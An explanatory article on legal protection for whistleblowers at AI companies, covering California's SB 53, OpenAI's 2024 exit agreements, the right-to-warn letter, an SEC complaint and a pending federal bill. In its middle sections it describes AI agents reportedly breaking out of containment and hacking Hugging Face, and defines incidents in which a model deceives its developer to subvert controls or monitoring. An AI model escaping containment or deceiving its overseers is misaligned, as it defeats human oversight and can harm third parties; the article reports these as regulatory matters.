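# Whistleblower Protection for Employees of AI Companies

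## Public safety reports and whistleblower law

Whistleblower law forbids employers to punish workers for reporting certain violations or dangers. Legislators have begun to write such rules specifically for companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), largely in statutes that also require those companies to publish documents about the safety of their models. A leading example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI.

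SB 53 gives the state two sources of information about a model. The developer must write reports, and it may not punish its employees for reporting certain matters themselves. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature named both whistleblower protections and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency. The approach follows *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose motto was "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. Officials need some way to learn what to check, and employee reports provide one.

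### What developers publish

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, an AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A "large" frontier developer, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties fall on large developers.

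A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company handles ten matters. These include the thresholds at which the company judges that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it then applies, and its review of both before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the company's use of outside assessors, its response to incidents, its internal governance, and its security for unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to run the model). The remaining matters are how the company manages risks from internal use, how it takes account of national and international standards, and when it revises the framework. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within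 30 days.

Developers must also publish a second document, the transparency report, for each new or substantially modified model. A smaller frontier developer's report must give a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. Developers that already release a system card, a longer technical document about a model, may put the information there.

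Within these headings the developer has wide discretion. The California State Assembly noted in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. However, a large developer breaks the law if it departs from its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, and no frontier developer may make such a statement about catastrophic risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), nobody else can sue over these duties, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation.

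### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Much of the Act depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which has a narrower meaning in the statute than in ordinary speech. A danger qualifies only if it has all of the following elements:

- **Likelihood.** The risk is foreseeable and material. The statute attaches no probability to either word.
- **Contribution.** The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model would materially contribute to the harm.
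- **Scale.** The harm would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property damage and losses above $1 billion. A fall in the value of shares does not count.
- **Single incident.** The harm arises from one incident. Separate smaller harms do not add up.
- **Route.** In that incident the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or it acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or, in a human, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

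The statute excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. It also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm a model caused in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

### What developers send to the state

Some information goes to officials, not the public. The main recipient is California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which runs a confidential portal to receive it, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Members of the public can also use the portal.

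Large developers send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal* use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. These summaries include information that is not in transparency reports, which developers must publish only when they deploy a model. The Act defines deployment as making the model available to third parties, so a company could use a powerful model in-house for months without publishing a report on it.

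All frontier developers, large or not, must also report critical safety incidents. For this purpose the Act recognises four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

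The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to report it to whatever authority suits the incident, such as a police or public safety agency. Legal summaries often misdescribe this 24-hour report as another filing with Cal OES. The Act does not define "discover", which leaves some room for argument about when both deadlines begin. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies to settle on a definition themselves. In November 2026 a panel of experts that Newsom had convened recommended cutting the 15 days to 48 hours, according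 to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

A shorter deadline would not change which events developers must report. Three of the four listed events qualify only after harm has occurred, while the fourth, deception, requires only a materially increased risk. The Institute for Law & AI points out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that a company that knows of a specific and substantial danger to the public therefore has no duty to report the danger itself to Cal OES.

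In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is unsurprising given the Act's wording. A cyberattack without human oversight is one of the listed routes to catastrophe, but the definition also requires deaths, injuries or losses. Loss of control counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. The deception clause might have applied, but it would have required proof both of deceptive techniques against OpenAI and of a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI has since called for California to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its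 AI safety laws*.

The Act's whistleblower chapter has its own definition of "critical safety incident", which includes theft of model weights even if the only result is damage to or loss of property. The chapter uses the term mainly to identify which employees it covers, so this wider definition does not expand the company's duty to report. A theft that cost a developer a great deal of money and injured nobody would meet this definition but not the one used for company reports.

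### What may stay unpublished

SB 53 also allows developers to redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. The Act does not require an official to approve a redaction in advance.

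There are good reasons for a rule of this kind. If a model does well on a test of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, the test record contains useful help with making one. Prompts that defeated a safeguard can be used to defeat it again, at least until the developer fixes the fault. A full account of how a company guards its model weights would help anyone planning to steal them. In each case, a careful publisher can tell readers that the problem exists and leave out the sensitive details that would show them how to exploit it.

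Keeping trade secrets confidential protects the developer from rivals and benefits the public only indirectly. A single redaction may serve both the developer's interest and the public's, and an outside reader who sees only the developer's description of it has little way to tell which weighed more.

The Legislature exempted the incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports that the state receives from California's public records law, because it found that they might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. From January 2027, Cal OES must give the Legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated report each year on the incidents it has reviewed.

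### How a whistleblower statute works

Almost all employment in the United States is "at will", meaning that an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or a law provides otherwise. Under that default alone, a company could dismiss a safety researcher for warning a state agency about its model, and she would have no legal claim.

Under a whistleblower statute, an employer keeps its general power to dismiss but may not use it to punish a protected disclosure, meaning a report that meets the statute's conditions. The statute prohibits only dismissals with that motive. Even where a court has issued a temporary order in favour of an employee under SB 53, the developer may still discipline or dismiss her for conduct unrelated to her retaliation claim.

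Whistleblower protection depends on who speaks, what they disclose, whom they tell and what they believe. California now has two statutes that bear on AI developers, both in its Labor Code. Section 1102.5 applies to all industries, and SB 53 added section 1107.1.

| Condition | General law (section 1102.5) | SB 53 (section 1107.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Any employee | A covered employee, meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
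| Subject | A violation of law | A breach of SB 53's transparency rules, or a catastrophic risk that puts the public's health or safety in specific and substantial danger |
| Recipient | A government or law enforcement agency, a public body holding an inquiry, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem |
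| Belief | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable cause to believe |

A report must satisfy all four conditions. An employee who gives a journalist accurate proof of a violation meets the conditions on subject and belief, but neither section lists the press as a recipient. An employee who reaches a wrong conclusion by misreading a test log can still be protected if a reasonable colleague might have misread it the same way. An unsupported hunch would not be enough.

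Some whistleblower statutes protect only reports of illegality, while others also protect reports of danger, and the difference matters especially for AI. If a developer promises in its framework to run a certain test and then skips it, it violates SB 53, and the general law protects any employee who reports the violation to a government agency. But a developer might run every test it promised, find that its model gives alarming help with a pathogen, and release the model anyway after the internal review that its framework prescribes. SB 53 does not ban the release of a dangerous model, so the company may have broken no law, and a statute that covers only reports of illegality might not protect an employee who reported the release.

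According to the Institute for Law & AI, California's general whistleblower law protects only reports of suspected legal violations, whereas New York's also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Institute considers this difference significant because novel AI risks often involve no clear breach of law. SB 53 narrows the gap in California, but only for covered employees who report dangers resulting from a catastrophic risk.

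The publication duties also help whistleblowers, because once the law forbids a developer to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, any of its employees can report a misleading statement as a violation. The Institute regards this as the first protection for employees who correct companies' claims about their safety frameworks by reporting to government authorities. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) had listed government access to vital information about risks among the purposes of whistleblower protection, along with law enforcement and the protection of employees who act in good faith.

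### An accurate report with something missing

A hypothetical case shows how the two halves of the law interact. A large frontier developer is about to release a model. Its transparency report summarises the biological-weapons tests that the company's framework calls for and correctly states that the model scored below the company's threshold. A week earlier, an engineer on the biological-risk team, working outside the official test plan, used an unusual series of prompts to get the model to correct a mistake in a dangerous laboratory procedure. The model had failed this task in every official test. Her managers sincerely believe that the result was a fluke. They leave it out of the report and go ahead with the release.

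Every sentence in the report is true. A lawyer might argue that the omission makes the report misleading, but the managers would answer that they acted reasonably and in good faith. They have no critical safety incident to report, because nobody has been hurt and the model has deceived no one. The duty to describe redactions doesn't cover a result that was never written into the document, so readers won't see a redaction either. The engineer cannot responsibly publish her evidence, because the prompts in it are dangerous.

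She could, however, take the result to the Attorney General's office, whose staff could read the prompts without releasing them. Her confidential report would give regulators a second way to learn of a danger that the public report omits or misstates.

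## Exit agreements at OpenAI and the right-to-warn letter

The engineer in that example would also have to think about the contracts she had signed. Employers commonly require staff to keep business information confidential, and some ask departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, promising not to criticise the company. On 17 May, Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI demanded such a promise for life. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned.

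Within two months, a group of current and former AI company employees published an open letter calling for a right to warn the public, and anonymous whistleblowers asked a federal regulator to investigate OpenAI's contracts. California has since restricted such contracts by statute, and a bill in Congress would do so nationally.

### What departing employees signed

OpenAI paid its employees partly in units, a form of equity that they earned, or "vested", on a schedule. When an employee resigned, OpenAI sent a letter (OpenAI 2024) pointing out that, under the original grant agreements, anyone with vested units had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep them. Start-up employees tend to assume that nobody can take vested equity away, any more than an employer could take back last year's salary, as Vox explained in a second report on 22 May.

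A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue over things that happened during the job. OpenAI's General Release did contain that promise, and it extended to claims about retaliation and whistleblowing. But an employee who signed it also accepted several other obligations:

- She could not make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI, or about its officers, employees or investors, in a way reasonably calculated to harm the company's reputation. The clause had no end date and no exception for statements that were true.
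- She had to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". She could tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but she was liable if any of them told somebody else.
- She could not disclose confidential information without written consent from the chief operating officer. The definition went well beyond trade secrets and included policies, operational procedures, staffing and practices.
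- If OpenAI established that she had broken the agreement, it could recover her equity and its legal costs.

She could therefore lose her equity either by refusing to sign or by signing and later speaking out. According to Piper, even acknowledging that the agreement existed would have violated it.

In return for giving up her right to criticise OpenAI, the employee kept her vested units, which she had already earned. The release listed nothing else that the company would give her. The grant agreements, as the letter described them, had always required a "release of claims". OpenAI could have argued that this requirement meant the units were never unconditionally hers, but few people would expect the phrase to include a lifelong ban on criticism.

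The release also lapsed if the employee did not sign it within seven days, so in practice she had much less time than the 60 days in the letter. Vox reviewed emails in which OpenAI representatives resisted requests for more time. When one employee asked for another week to study the documents, a representative said the company required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

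After one former employee declined to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and instead told him that he would be unable to take part in future tender offers. Private companies organise these sales so that holders of their equity can turn it into cash. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so someone excluded from every tender offer might own units worth millions of dollars on paper and have no way to sell them.

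The secrecy clause made the exit agreements harder to challenge. People who had signed could not warn their colleagues what to expect. Outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because she had no concerns or because she had promised not to voice them. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the agreements silenced hundreds of former employees, and many current employees did not know about them.

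### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's response

Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement, which he considered unethical. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that his refusal put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. VentureBeat reported that he had joined the company hoping it would invest more in safety research as its systems became more capable, and left after concluding that it had not.

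Kokotajlo had not signed the release, so its secrecy clause did not bind him, and he could confirm publicly that he had given up the money by leaving without signing. The arrangement was therefore most likely to become public through a leak or through someone willing to give up a large sum.

After Piper's report, OpenAI told her it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her this was a change from the policy as they had understood it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the assurance the next day. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, apologised for it, and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

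Documents that former employees gave to Vox complicated these accounts. Kwon had signed a termination letter that stated the 60-day condition in plain language. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the holding company that managed the equity. Under those documents, departing employees would lose their vested units if they did not sign a release within 60 days. The company could also reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed, and it had absolute discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge.

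Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman did know. They show that he approved the power to cancel equity about a year before he denied knowing of its use, but they don't prove that he had read the clauses or knew what his staff were telling people who resigned. A chief executive may well sign long legal documents without studying them, but that would be a poor excuse when they grant a power this large.

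OpenAI's other claim, that it never took anyone's vested equity, may well be true. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because the threat could work without being carried out. Vox reported that most former employees gave in under the pressure.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees, promising not to cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed. On its face, this covered Kokotajlo as well. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit documents and release former employees from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual. People with mutual clauses, in which the company also promises not to disparage the employee, remained bound. They may have been some of the more senior leavers, who are better placed to negotiate individual terms.

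The announcement also left the issue of tender offers unresolved. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked and that it did not expect this to change. Vox urged the company to turn that expectation into a commitment.

Outsiders could not easily tell how many former employees OpenAI had released, because anyone it had missed was still bound to secrecy. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out that few people had publicly confirmed their release. It compared the problem to secret government demands for customer data. Some internet companies had responded to that problem by posting a statement that they had never received such a demand. If a company did receive one, it could take the statement down, and customers would understand why without being told. A former employee could similarly state, while it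 was true, that no agreement prevented her from criticising OpenAI.

Some former employees now criticise OpenAI openly. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a federal judge for permission to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In the brief, they accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission (Fortune, 2025).

### The letter and its four demands

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement obligations, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who worked there at the time and had previously worked at Anthropic. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey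 Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

Six of the thirteen signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Nanda was the only current employee of any company to give his name. This fits the letter's statement that some signatories feared retaliation, and it suggests that OpenAI's promises to former employees did little to reassure current ones.

The signatories argued that AI companies have a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the various risks are. Companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. Employees could share it themselves, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside the company. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little protection because they focused on illegal activity,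 and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

The letter called on companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that prohibit criticism of it over risk-related concerns, and it will not retaliate for such criticism by hindering any vested economic benefit.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former employees can raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
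3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property are appropriately protected.
4. It will not retaliate against current and former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The condition about trade secrets still allows an employee to tell the public that her company cut its safety testing short, or that managers overruled the people responsible for it, since she can do so without revealing how the model works. But the condition is written to protect the company's commercial interests, so it gives no reason to withhold instructions for misusing a model if they have no commercial value.

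### Going public as a last resort

The principle on confidential information is the most far-reaching of the four, because it would protect employees who publish material they had promised to keep secret. The signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They also accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns with its board, regulators and an independent organisation, employees should use that process first. Until then, they argued, employees should remain free to take their concerns to the public.

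This gives companies a reason to build a good process, since employees would then have fewer justifiable cases for going public. However, the letter does not explain who decides whether a process is adequate or when it has failed. If an employee reports a danger and her company's board investigates, disagrees with her and allows the release, she and the board may disagree about whether the process worked. The letter also does not say how long she must wait before going public, which matters when a company may be days away from releasing a model.

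OpenAI's exit agreements are a good argument for allowing people to go public. The equity provision had existed since 2019, and by Kwon's account the company's own team had noticed it about a month before he wrote to staff. Yet OpenAI announced a change only after Piper's report, and within a week it had released most of its former employees.

But the example has limits, because a criminal cannot do harm with the text of an employment contract. Nobody can take back dangerous technical information once it is public, and an employee who knows only some of the facts may misjudge the danger or the value of what she reveals. The engineer in the previous section's example could usefully tell the public about her result without releasing the prompts. The letter's request that people avoid unnecessary releases should keep the prompts private, though this depends on her judgement.

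A similar idea has since appeared as a proposal for federal law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, analysed the bill of that name for two organisations that support it in principle: the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that assists people inside AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank. They observed that the bill is silent on disclosure to the public, so an employee who gives up on official channels loses all protection. They recommended protecting public disclosure in three situations:

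- The employee has already reported the matter, inside or outside the company, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period.
- She reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
- She reasonably believes that reporting through those channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

Their version resolves some questions the letter left open. An employee would not have to wait when the danger is imminent, and her decision would be judged by whether her belief was reasonable, a test courts already apply to whistleblowers. It excludes classified information from protection but has no equivalent exclusion for unclassified details that could help an attacker, which might easily include a model's answers to questions about pathogens.

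### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed formal complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces the laws protecting investors, about OpenAI's contracts. On 1 July they sent a letter to the agency's chairman, Gary Gensler, which became public later that month. The letter alleged that OpenAI's agreements prohibited employees from telling the SEC about violations of securities law and made them waive any right to a whistleblower award, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024).

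The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which prohibits any action to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. Prohibited actions include enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such communication. The rule has an exception for certain information connected with the legal representation of a client.

Two features make the rule unusually strong. Bishop notes in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* that it begins with the words "no person", so it could seemingly apply to anyone. OpenAI therefore cannot assume that being a private company exempts it. According to Gitau and colleagues, the SEC can also act against a contract without showing that it kept a particular employee from reporting. Such proof would be hard to get, since the employees whom a contract deters most effectively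 never contact regulators.

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Rule 21F-17 Violations* describes a well-known case in which Kellogg Brown & Root paid a $130,000 penalty over a restrictive confidentiality agreement. The law firm represented the whistleblower in that case, and one of its founders, Stephen Kohn, also represented the OpenAI whistleblowers. A fine of that size would matter very little to OpenAI, which was worth some $80 billion in May 2024. An SEC case would probably have more effect through the precedent it set and an order to rewrite the contracts.

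The exit documents that Vox published partly support the allegations. Two sections of the General Release allowed an employee to give information to government agencies, so the claim that OpenAI banned all contact with the SEC does not fit that version. But the section on confidential information required written consent from the chief operating officer before any disclosure, with no exception for agencies. A lawyer could reconcile these provisions by reading the document as a whole, but an employee with seven days to sign might have concluded that she needed the company's permission to report the company to an agency.

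The allegation about awards has a clearer basis in the text. The SEC pays awards to some people whose reports lead to successful enforcement, and under the General Release, employees gave up money they might obtain through an agency's proceedings. One section mentions only recovery from OpenAI, which would not obviously include a payment from the SEC. Another refers to "any monetary or other recovery" when an agency pursues claims on the employee's behalf, and the whistleblowers could argue that this wording was broad enough to discourage people from seeking an award.

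The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* reported Kohn's statement that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not determine at the time whether the agency had opened an investigation. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long campaigned against restrictive confidentiality agreements, wrote to Altman on 1 August 2024 (Grassley, 2024). He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions, how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities and whether the company had let them, and how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. In May 2025 he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

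The rule is narrow, however. If an AI company told investors that it had completed its safety tests when it had not, an employee could report that to the SEC as possible fraud. But like California's general whistleblower law, the rule does not cover dangers that involve no violation. A rule for AI companies would need to cover reports about such dangers, and reports to agencies other than the SEC.

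### Limits on silencing contracts in SB 53 and the federal bill

SB 53 contains such a rule for some employees. A frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025). A developer can therefore break the law just by making such a contract, before anyone tries to report anything.

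It is less clear how SB 53 would apply to an agreement like OpenAI's. SB 53 prohibits contracts that "prevent" disclosure, whereas Rule 21F-17 prohibits any action that "impedes" it. A company might argue that a release with an express exception for government agencies does not prevent disclosure, even if its other clauses are confusing enough to discourage it. OpenAI's release also took effect on the employee's last day or later, when she no longer worked for the company, so it may fall outside a ban that refers to a covered employee.

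Much of the 2024 agreement also falls outside SB 53. This part of the Act would not forbid a promise never to criticise the company in public, because a researcher who signed one could still warn the Attorney General, or any of the Act's other listed recipients, about a dangerous model.

Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, employees could not waive their rights by contract, so an employer could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected disclosure. The bill would cover former employees as well as current ones, which would remove the doubt about timing. It would also stop companies from using pre-dispute arbitration clauses to keep disclosures from surfacing. OpenAI's General Release had a similar clause, which sent disputes over the agreement to a private arbitrator in San Francisco.

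Gitau and colleagues argue that the bill's approach to contracts helps people who already know their rights and are willing to risk a dispute with their employer, but comes too late for a larger group who stay silent because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that a contract forbids them to speak. Companies could therefore keep using clauses that no court would enforce. The OpenAI episode supports this argument, since an employee who received that letter had only days to decide whether to risk assuming the clause was invalid.

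They propose adding a ban modelled on Rule 21F-17. An employer could not impede, restrict or discourage protected activity, including by imposing or threatening to enforce any agreement that "could reasonably be understood" to restrict it. The test would be what an employee would take a contract to mean, rather than what it legally requires. Under that test, OpenAI's consent requirement might have been unlawful even though other sections of the release allowed reports to agencies.

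| Rule | What the employer may not do | Which communications it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 21F-17 | Take any action to impede a report, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement | Those with SEC staff about possible violations of securities law |
| SB 53 | Make or enforce a contract or policy that prevents a report | A covered employee's protected disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people in the company |
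| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced | Enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who has made a protected disclosure | Protected disclosures to federal authorities, Congress or certain people in the company |
| The same bill, with the proposed ban | Impose, keep or threaten to enforce an agreement that someone could reasonably understand to restrict a report | The same disclosures |

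A broad ban burdens employers, who have a legitimate interest in confidentiality, because a test based on what an employee might reasonably understand makes it harder to know in advance which clauses are lawful. Employers could reduce this uncertainty by stating clearly, next to each confidentiality clause, that it does not apply to reports the law protects. This would take a company little effort, and it would have removed most of the confusion over OpenAI's consent requirement.

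None of these rules would give employees a right to criticise their company in the press. Even the proposed ban protects only activity the bill covers, so it would not protect public statements unless Congress also adopted the separate recommendation on public disclosure.

### What remains for company policy

Some of what the letter asked for therefore depends on what companies promise voluntarily. OpenAI had partly met the letter's request on criticism before it appeared, by dropping the non-disparagement clause from its standard documents and promising not to cancel vested units. But the letter covers every agreement that prohibits criticism over risks, so a company that followed it could not keep the mutual clauses that OpenAI left in place. The phrase "any vested economic benefit" is also broad enough to include the chance to sell units in a tender offer, which OpenAI had threatened to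 withhold.

The law has moved closer to the letter on anonymous reporting, because SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an internal channel for it. The signatories also wanted a route to an independent organisation with technical expertise. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists such an organisation as a recipient of reports, so a company that wanted to offer this route would have to authorise it in its own policy.

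Company policy matters most for disclosures to the public, which the statutes protect least. A whistleblowing policy can specify which criticisms employees are free to make, but outsiders can compare it with the letter's demands only if the company publishes it. AIWI runs a campaign called Publish Your Policies as part of its work to strengthen company reporting channels, according to Gitau and colleagues. Publication would also let job applicants read the terms before they join, which OpenAI's secrecy clause made difficult in 2024.

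The letter does not say who decides that the internal process has failed, how long an employee must wait for an answer, or which details she must leave out if she goes public. A policy that followed the letter would have to settle these questions. It might allow the engineer with the biological test result to announce that the company had released a model despite an alarming result, provided that she gave the prompts only to officials. Without such a policy or a change in the law, she would risk losing her job by making the same announcement.

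## The laws, the pending bills and the people they protect

Whether the engineer could safely report her test result depends on where she works and who employs her. California has a whistleblower statute written for AI developers. New York and Illinois have general whistleblower statutes that also apply to AI companies. A bill pending in Congress would cover the whole country.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Date of effect | Protected persons |
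|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | In force | Older than SB 53 | Any employee |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Never took effect | Employees, and contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm |
| California SB 53 (Labor Code, section 1107.1) | In force | 1 January 2026 | Covered employees of frontier developers |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | In force | January 2022 in its present form | Current and former employees, and individual contractors |
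| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | 1 January 2027 | No whistleblower section as passed in 2025; staff rely on section 740 |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | In force | January 2025 in its present form | Employees |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in Congress | None | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Grassley–Coons amendment to the defence bill | Proposed in June 2026 | None | Nearly the same as the bill above |

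### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against critical harms and barred them from punishing employees who warned the state about them. Its definition of "employee" included contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who helped to assess or manage the risk of those harms, as well as corporate officers.

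Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He asked a group of experts for advice, which became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in early 2025 as a much smaller measure. It kept SB 1047's employee protections and its plan for a public computing cluster, but dropped the safety duties that had drawn most of the opposition. Wiener added the transparency duties that summer, after the experts had reported. The bill therefore protected employees before it required companies to publish the documents that those protections now help officials check.

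A late amendment removed contractors from SB 53, so the Act that Newsom signed protects only employees. This was a significant loss. The Institute for Law & AI points out that frontier companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Some contractors stay for long periods and hold management roles.

A contractor might still be able to show that she is legally an employee. The Institute thinks a court could accept this argument from someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract. California's Labor Code presumes that a paid worker is an employee unless the company proves that she works free of its control, that her work is outside its usual business, and that she has an independent trade. A frontier developer would have trouble arguing that testing models is outside its usual business. But the Code has many exceptions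 for professionals and for dealings between businesses, and the contractor would have to establish that she is an employee before a court considered whether the developer had retaliated.

The Act excludes some other people who may know about a danger or suffer for someone else's report:

- **Staff of smaller developers.** The new section binds only frontier developers. The Institute could identify just two from public information in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI. Newer models have probably added others, but developers seldom publish how much computing they used, so an employee may not know whether her company qualifies.
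- **Staff outside California.** The Labor Code governs only employees whose contracts fall under California law. A researcher in a company's London office would ordinarily have to rely on British law.
- **Relatives.** The European Union's whistleblower directive also protects family members from retaliation, but SB 53 does not. The Institute considers this a strong deterrent in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. A researcher might accept the risk to her own job and still stay silent to protect her husband's.

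### Two tiers of protection

What an employee of a frontier developer may report depends on her role. Any employee may report a breach of law, including a breach of SB 53, but only a covered employee may report a catastrophic risk that involves no breach of law.

The first tier covers many employees besides safety staff. An accountant, for example, could report that her company had changed its safety framework without publishing a justification, left required information out of a transparency report, or missed the 15-day deadline for telling Cal OES about a critical safety incident.

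SB 53's new section says covered employees may report breaches of the transparency rules, but it does not clearly extend that provision to anyone else. Other employees rely on the general law, section 1102.5, which gives them much the same protection.

The engineer on the biological-risk team almost certainly qualifies for the second tier as a covered employee. A colleague who designs the product's user interface might see the same test result and warn the Attorney General. If the company has broken no law, California's statutes would not protect her, even if she is right about the danger.

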